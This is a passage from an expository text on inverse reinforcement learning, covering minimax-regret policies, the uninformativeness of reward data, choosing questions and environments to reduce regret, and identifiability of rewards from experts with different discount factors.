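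If a fraction q of future patients receives the new treatment, the regret is 0.4(1 − q) when its cure rate is 0.9 and 0.2q when its cure rate is 0.3. The worst-case regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 2/3, which gives a minimax regret of about 0.13. Manski derived the general rule that if the established treatment's cure rate is k and the new one's is between L and U, with k in between, the fraction that minimises worst-case regret is (U − k)/(U − L). A policy that maximised the guaranteed cure rate would instead give everyone the established treatment, however high U was.

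Giving different treatments to similar patients corresponds to using a randomised policy. Jörg Stoye, another econometrician, extended Manski's analysis to more than two treatments. He also found that in finite samples, a planner who minimises worst-case regret should sometimes choose as if the sample were complete, provided the amount of missing data is small enough.

### How uninformative the data are for a given use

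A designer might use reward data for more than choosing a policy. Lazzati and Metelli describe each use by the set of possible outputs and a loss L(r, x), the harm done by output x if r is the true reward. They recommend the output whose largest loss over the consistent set is smallest. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that use.

The table applies their definition to the original two-action case, where the consistent set is (1, 0) and (0, 1).

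| Use | Loss | Best output | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a given policy | Difference in return from that policy | The same policy | 0 |
| Find a good policy | Regret | A fair coin toss | 0.5 |
| Recover the reward function | Euclidean distance | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Say how much better a is than b | Absolute error | 0 | 1 |

Although the same data are perfect for imitation, they don't help estimate the difference between a and b. A designer who can't tolerate this much uninformativeness has to collect more data, accept a weaker guarantee or assume more about the person.

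### When the output is a reward function

Sometimes a designer must output a reward function, for example because someone else will do the planning. The best choice is the Chebyshev centre of the consistent set, which is the reward function whose largest loss against any member is smallest. This smallest worst-case loss is the Chebyshev radius, and the largest loss between two members is the diameter.

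The centre may lie outside the set. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the true rewards of three actions are either (1, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0.5), and the loss is the regret of a planner that optimises the reward function it is given, with ties broken in the worst way. Outputting either of these functions risks a regret of 1. Outputting (0, 0, 1) makes the planner take the third action, which has a regret of 0.5 in both cases, so this output has a lower worst-case regret even though the data rule it out as the true reward. The same holds if the set includes every weighted average of the two functions, because none of those averages makes the third action the only best one.

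The centre can also lie outside the set when the loss is an ordinary distance. Suppose the set consists of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all their averages, and the loss is the largest error in any entry. Each entry can be 1 or −1, and only an estimate of 0 is within 1 of both, so the centre is (0, 0, 0). This is outside the set because the entries of every member add up to at least 1.

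Choosing an arbitrary member of the set can lead to a loss as large as the diameter. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the diameter is at most twice the radius, because the loss between two members is at most the sum of their losses to the centre. The loss from an arbitrary choice is then at most twice the best bound. For Euclidean distance, the diameter is also at least √2 times the radius, so unless the set is a single point, the worst choice of member has a worst-case loss at least 41 per cent larger than the centre's.

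Regret does not obey the triangle inequality. A planner that optimises the reward (0, 1) has a regret of 1 if the true reward is (1, 0) and 0.5 if it is (0.5, 0), while a planner that optimises (0.5, 0) has no regret under (1, 0). The first regret exceeds the sum of the other two, so the factor of two does not apply to planning. With an optimal expert, for example, the set includes the reward function that is 0 everywhere. Lazzati and Metelli show that a planner that optimises this function can lose the whole return, H, although the minimax regret is 0.

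### Rob-ReL

No single algorithm computes the best output for every use. Lazzati and Metelli's Rob-ReL estimates how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations from experts who are within a stated amount t of optimal, and noiseless comparisons between trajectories or between policies. Among the reward functions consistent with these data, it finds the largest and smallest possible difference in return between the two policies. It outputs the midpoint and reports half the width of the range as the worst-case error. Both searches are convex problems, so a method that takes small steps towards the solution cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

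When the algorithm has to estimate the policies and transition probabilities from samples, its error is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The reported worst-case error is also within ε of the true one. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of sampled runs needed to estimate each policy is at most of order

(SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²)) × ln(1/δ)

for S states, A actions and H steps. Learning the experts' environments takes somewhat more.

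Some reward function must satisfy every condition with slack of at least ξ, and halving ξ quadruples the bound on the sample size. This requirement rules out assuming that an expert is exactly optimal, because an expert's shortfall can never be below zero. A user with an optimal expert would have to set the allowed shortfall t above zero, which enlarges the consistent set.

The experiment with Alice, described earlier, used a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. She gave one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment did not test the sampling guarantee. They confirmed the algorithm's output by searching a fine grid of reward functions.

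The range found for the first policy's advantage, −0.62 to 1.02, includes zero, so it does not settle which policy is better. It can still guide a choice between them. Following the first policy with probability 1.02/1.64, or 0.62, limits the regret relative to the better policy to 0.386. This is less than half the estimate's worst-case error of 0.82, so the same data may be more useful for choosing between two policies than for measuring the difference between them.

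### Objections to the worst case

A worst-case choice can depend on a reward function that nobody believes is correct. In the example where the two aims led to different policies, let b be worth L under r2 instead of 0.5. The policy that minimises worst-case regret then picks a with probability 1/(1 + L), which is 2/3 when L is 0.5, 1/2 when L is 1 and 1/6 when L is 5. If a designer adds a far-fetched case in which b is worth 5, the policy therefore picks b most of the time, because the calculation does not use the probability of that case.

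Bounding the set raises the same problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the set of reward functions consistent with an expert's behaviour is unbounded, so worst-case regret in a new environment may be unbounded too, as it was for the parcel robot. Researchers usually require each reward to lie between −1 and 1, but it is unclear how this choice biases the result compared with another bound. The objection is much weaker if the rewards have a real limit, but a designer who chose the limit for convenience should at least recompute the policy with a different one.

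### Averaging over reward functions

The usual alternative is to put a probability distribution, or prior, on the reward functions and minimise average regret. As explained earlier, the best policy then maximises the return under the mean reward, so once the mean is known, the designer solves only one planning problem. With equal probabilities on r1 and r2 in the running example, the mean rewards are 0.5 for a and 0.25 for b, so the best policy always picks a. Its average regret is 0.25, the lowest possible, but its worst-case regret is 0.5 and its guaranteed reward is 0.

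The quality of the result depends on the prior, and a prior that looks neutral may favour some actions over others. Suppose a person can go left to a room with one dish or right to a room with two, and can eat one dish. If the three dishes' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the best dish is on the right with probability 2/3. The prior therefore favours going right before anyone has observed the person. Turner proves more generally that in many environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open.

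In the centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli treat this as a bias and replace the uniform prior with one under which an expert is equally likely to demonstrate any deterministic policy. They do this by bounding the values of states and the disadvantage of each action, instead of the rewards. It is debatable whether the new prior is more neutral, since someone who cares about food is in fact more likely to choose the room with two dishes. They present the prior as a mathematical tool for reaching a compromise and do not claim that real rewards follow it.

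Its practical advantage is that the average of the consistent rewards, called the centroid, has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, after rescaling, each action the expert takes has reward 1 and every other action in the states the expert visits has reward 0. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, an action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. The noisy muffin eater's three foods get rewards of ln 0.6, ln 0.3 and ln 0.1, or about −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and the differences between these rewards are correct.

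The formula for an optimal expert needs few demonstrations. If the expert visits 20 states, each on at least 10 per cent of runs, 60 runs are enough to compute the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability. In the expert's own environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward.

In a new environment, a policy that optimises the centroid tends to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli simulated an expert who walks to the right across a grid and stops, then reversed the controls so that the action for moving right moved left. The policy that optimised the centroid resembled one that mimics the expert's recorded visits and actions as closely as possible. Repeating the actions is sensible if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but if the expert wanted to reach the cells on the right, it moves the agent away from them. The centroid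 also doesn't help after exit A closes, because it assigns 0 to both B and C. A planner may therefore always take B, which guarantees nothing.

### Keeping part of the guarantee

A designer can combine average and worst-case regret, for example by minimising a weighted sum of the two, which is still a linear programme for a finite list. In the running example with equal probabilities, the best policy always picks a if worst-case regret has a weight below 1/3, and picks a with probability 2/3 if the weight is above 1/3. A small change in the weight can therefore change the policy abruptly.

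Minimising average regret subject to a cap on worst-case regret is easier to interpret. With a cap of 0.4, the best policy picks a with probability 0.8. This policy gives up some average reward for a stated guarantee, and choosing it still requires a prior and a boundary around the consistent set.

A trusted baseline policy removes the need for a prior. The designer maximises z, the smallest improvement over the baseline, subject to f·ri − fB·ri ≥ z for every reward function ri, where fB contains the baseline's visit frequencies. The imitation methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire have this form, with the expert as the baseline. A constant added to every policy's return cancels in the subtraction, and the search for the worst reward function is a linear programme because the baseline is fixed.

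Suppose the baseline in the running example is a fair coin toss. Picking action a more often lowers the return under r2, and picking it less often lowers the return under r1, so only the coin toss is at least as good as the baseline under both. The table compares the coin toss with the other choices, using equal probabilities for the average.

| Aim | Probability of picking a | Return under r1 | Return under r2 | Worst-case regret | Average regret |
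|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed reward | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Improvement on a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average regret, capped at 0.4 in the worst case | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average regret | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Requiring the policy never to do worse than the coin toss raises the worst-case regret from 0.33 to 0.50. That increase may be acceptable when the baseline has a good record and any decline would be harmful. If the baseline is poor, a policy can improve on it under every reward function and still fall far short of the best available return.

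## Choosing further data by how far they lower the bound

If the best policy still has too much worst-case regret, the designer can collect more data. The value of a further question or demonstration is the amount by which it lowers the minimax regret. To calculate this, the designer takes each possible answer, removes the reward functions it rules out, and solves the linear programme for regret again. The minimax regret cannot rise, because removing reward functions cannot increase any policy's worst-case regret.

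A question can rule out many reward functions and still leave the bound unchanged. Suppose we add a third action c to the original two-action case, worth some x between 0 and 0.4, so the rewards are (1, 0, x) or (0, 1, x). Tossing a coin between a and b has a regret of 1/2, and c is worth too little to improve on that. Asking whether c is worth more than 0.2 halves the set of possible reward functions, and so does asking whether a is better than b, but only the second question lowers the minimax regret, from 1/2 to 0.

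The averaging argument explains the difference. If an answer has the same probability under every reward function with positive weight in the proof, those weights still prove the same bound after the question. So a question must help distinguish those reward functions to lower the bound.

The value of a question, like uninformativeness, depends on what the answer will be used for. The question about c does not help in choosing a policy, but it would help in estimating c's reward.

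### Three possible questions

Suppose one of three actions, A, B and C, is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The minimax regret is 2/3. The table shows the regret that remains after one question, with the average taken over the three equally likely reward functions.

| Question | Minimax regret left, worst answer | Minimax regret left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Is A better than B? (ties broken at random) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
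| Is A worth more than 1/2? | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Is A better than B? (ties recorded as ties) | 0 | 0 |

If the person must name A or B and names A, the good action is either A or, if she was guessing, C. Two possibilities remain, so the minimax regret is 1/2. If she can also report a tie, the same question always identifies the good action.

Repeating the forced choice helps if she breaks the tie anew each time, because two different answers show that C is the good action. The algorithm can limit its expected regret to 1/3 with two answers and to about 0.002 with ten. If she always breaks the tie the same way, repeating the choice gives the algorithm no new information.

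If we ask whether A is worth more than 1/2, the remaining regret is 0 if the answer is yes and 1/2 if it is no. The average regret is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. This question is better than the forced choice on average, but no better in the worst case. Averaging requires a prior, which we use only to choose the question. A bad prior may waste a question, but it doesn't affect the guarantee computed after the answer.

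### Asking about the rewards that matter

Solving the programme for every possible question would be slow. Regan and Boutilier, who first presented their method in 2009, use a shortcut for tasks where each reward has known upper and lower limits. They ask the person whether the reward for one action in one state is at least b. The question can be posed as a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between two other outcomes, so the person need not think in numbers.

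The shortcut starts from the policy with the lowest worst-case regret and the policy that beats it by the most. It scores each state-action pair by multiplying the width of its reward's range by the larger of the two policies' visit frequencies for that pair. The next question splits the highest-scoring range in half.

Regan and Boutilier compared this rule with one that always splits the widest range, using 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each. The regret-based rule reached a minimax regret of zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8 per cent of the total width of the ranges still unresolved. The other rule reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent but lowered the regret more slowly. Under either rule, each question halves one side of a box of possible rewards, so the two boxes have the same volume after the same number of questions, and we cannot use volume to judge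 which rule is better.

The policies were close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions proved it. In a larger simulation of dividing computing resources between two servers, the minimax regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the regret-based rule had asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs. The simulated users always answered correctly, but real people would make mistakes.

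The shortcut can miss a useful question. Suppose a is worth between 0 and 1, b exactly 0.4, and c between −1 and 0.5. The minimax-regret policy chooses a or b with equal probability. Its regret is 0.3 if a is worth 1, and also 0.3 if a is worth 0 and c is worth 0.5. If the program returns only the first worst case, the rival policy takes a, so c gets a score of zero. But learning that c is worth less than −0.25 would lower the minimax regret from 0.3 to 0.24. Scoring every worst case that has positive weight in the averaging argument would avoid this mistake.

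### Choosing where to watch an expert

A designer can also choose the environment in which an expert acts. In the closed-exit example, demonstrations with all three exits open leave a minimax regret of 1/2 once A closes. Another demonstration with only B closed adds nothing, because the expert still takes A. Closing A for one demonstration shows which of B and C is at least as good as the other, and the regret falls to 0.

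*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) presents a two-stage algorithm for a learner that can choose any transition probabilities and then see what an optimal expert would do in every state.

1. It pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in a state or move to its partner. The preferred states go on to the next round, until one best state remains. A similar process finds the worst state.
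2. In every other state, it offers a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. Changing the odds narrows down the state's reward.

Locating the rewards of d states to within ε takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments. With 64 states, six experiments find the best state, six find the worst, and six more locate every other reward to within 0.01 on a scale from the worst state to the best. Eighteen experiments are enough because each one reveals a choice in all 64 states.

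A designer can usually choose only from certain environments. In that case, Amin and Singh choose the one that removes the most volume from the consistent set, assuming the least helpful response. If the best possible plan guarantees a certain reduction in n experiments, their method comes within ε of that reduction in at most n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

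They tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner could add walls to make different mazes. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried had an error above 5 on the worst-estimated square.

The guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an experiment never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier. Minimax regret does not have this property. Suppose one unknown action out of four is worth 1, the other three are worth 0, and a fifth, safe action is worth 0.6. The minimax regret is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 after the first two actions are found to be bad, because the safe action is still the best choice. Learning that the third is also bad identifies the good action and lowers the regret to 0. A rule that judges each question only by the regret after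 its worst answer would therefore give no reason to ask about the first action. Averaging over answers avoids the problem here, since the first question has a one-in-four chance of finding the good action.

### When each mistake brings a demonstration

Sometimes the algorithm cannot choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a machine that performs a series of tasks for the same person. The reward in each task is the sum of a known reward specific to that task, such as a bonus for parking a car, and an unknown reward shared by all tasks, such as one for courtesy to pedestrians. If the machine's policy loses more than ε per step, on a discounted average, the person shows it an optimal policy.

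If the machine can choose the tasks, it can learn the unknown reward to within ε from a number of demonstrations of order log(1/ε). It adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes whether the person prefers to stay there. Comparing the unknown reward with these known amounts also reveals its scale, which optimal behaviour alone cannot reveal.

If an adversary chooses the tasks, the machine keeps an ellipsoid of reward functions that contains the true one, and follows the best policy for the reward function at the ellipsoid's centre. When the machine makes a mistake, the person's policy is better than the machine's under the true reward but no better under the central one. This comparison cuts the ellipsoid through its centre, and the machine fits a smaller ellipsoid around the half that contains the true reward.

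With d unknown reward values, each mistake reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), which is about 4 per cent for d = 10. No cut removes a reward function within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume cannot keep shrinking. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this upper bound is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks there are. Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm makes at least order d·log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. If the person shows a single run instead of a whole policy, the upper bound grows by a factor of order 1/ε² because individual runs are noisy.

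This approach uses demonstrations only to resolve ambiguity that has caused a loss. If every task is the same, the machine can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes, even if many reward functions remain possible. But the bound limits only the number of mistakes, not the harm each one does, so it is of little use when a single mistake could be disastrous.

### Two people with different discount factors

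Observing a second noisily rational expert can remove the ambiguity that potential shaping causes. As shown earlier, one expert's policy gives r(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)], where V can be any function of the state. A second expert with the same reward gives another equation of this form, with her own policy and unknown function in place of π and V, and the right-hand sides of the two equations must be equal.

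Cao and colleagues prove when this is enough. Let the experts have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and let E₁ and E₂ be averages over next states in their environments. Consider every pair of functions w₁ and w₂ for which

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every state s and action a.

If at least one function in each such pair is constant, the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant. Any other pair corresponds to a change in the reward that cannot be detected from either policy.

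In the parcel robot example, the original reward function gives 1 for taking the left corridor, while the shaped one gives −4 for that and 5 for leaving room X. Going right is worth 0 under both. A person with β = 1 who does not discount goes left 73 per cent of the time under either function. For a person with the same β and a discount factor of 0.5, going left is worth 1 under the original function and −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 under the shaped one. She goes left 73 per cent of the time under the original and 18 per cent under the shaped one, so watching her would distinguish the two functions. Watching the first person after the builders' change would also distinguish them, since that person would go left 73 per cent of the time under the original function and 2 per cent under the shaped one.

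Cao and colleagues also show that a deadline can replace the second expert if the reward is the same at every step, any reward at the deadline is known, and the person's actions can sufficiently change how much time they spend in different states. With one step left, a person with the shaped reward would not have time to collect the 5 for leaving room X, so they would go left only 2 per cent of the time.

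### How the condition fails

Now suppose both corridors lead to room X, and the shaped function gives −4 for going left, −5 for going right and 5 for leaving the room. For a person with discount factor γ, going left is worth −4 + 5γ and going right −5 + 5γ, so left is better by 1 whatever γ is, as it is under the original function. Data from any number of people with different discount factors therefore cannot distinguish the two functions. If builders later send the left corridor to room Y, going left is again worth 1 under the original function and −4 under the shaped one, while going right is worth 0 under both, and the minimax regret for this pair is still 0.8.

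Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an exact test for such cases in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test subtracts each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences into one matrix. Two different discount factors in the same environment identify the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

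Subtracting the equations above for two actions shows that both actions lead to the same average value of γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂. If the rank is |S| − 1, only a constant function has this property for all actions, so γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ is constant. The original equation then makes w₁ − w₂ constant too, and since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, both w₁ and w₂ are constant.

The theorem also requires the right discount factors. Suppose the corridors again lead to different rooms, the shaped function is the true reward, and the second person's discount factor is 0.9. Going left is worth −4 + 4.5 = 0.5 to her. An algorithm that uses 0.5 as her discount factor solves x + y = 1 and x + 0.5y = 0.5 for the corridor reward x and the exit reward y, and gets x = 0 and y = 1. The calculated consistent set then contains only one reward function, up to a constant, and it is wrong. After the builders' change, the algorithm assigns left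 and right equal value, so it may go left and lose 4.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that wrong discount factors can exclude the true reward in this way. Adding experts can make the error detectable, and in the paper's experiments with many experts, only a small set of discount factors was consistent with any reward function.

Even correct discount factors may be too close together to be useful. In the parcel example, the exit reward is the difference between the two people's values for going left, divided by the difference between their discount factors. If these factors are 0.99 and 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the values becomes an error of 1 in the exit reward. Estimating just one person's value with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 50,000 observed choices.

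### What more of the same data cannot reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes independently of what anyone does. Suppose a machine watches people decide whether to carry umbrellas. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days changes none of their decisions, whatever their discount factors and however often it rains. The ambiguity is harmless while the machine only hands out umbrellas. If it later books holidays, it has to choose between a rainy destination and a sunny one, and the umbrella decisions don't show which the person prefers.

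Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward function consistent with two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even if the data do not identify the true reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) select environments for a more demanding aim, a reward that transfers to any dynamics.

No experiment with optimal experts can resolve some other ambiguities, but these do no harm. Amin and Singh give the example of a constant reward function, which adds nothing to the minimax regret because every policy has zero regret under it. They also mention the scale of the reward, which affects only the size of any remaining regret.

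Resolving other ambiguities, such as the relative importance of the two repairs or the goals of a person with an unknown planner, requires a different kind of data or another assumption. In the holiday example, the designer could ask the person which destination she prefers, and a truthful answer would lower the minimax regret for that choice to zero.
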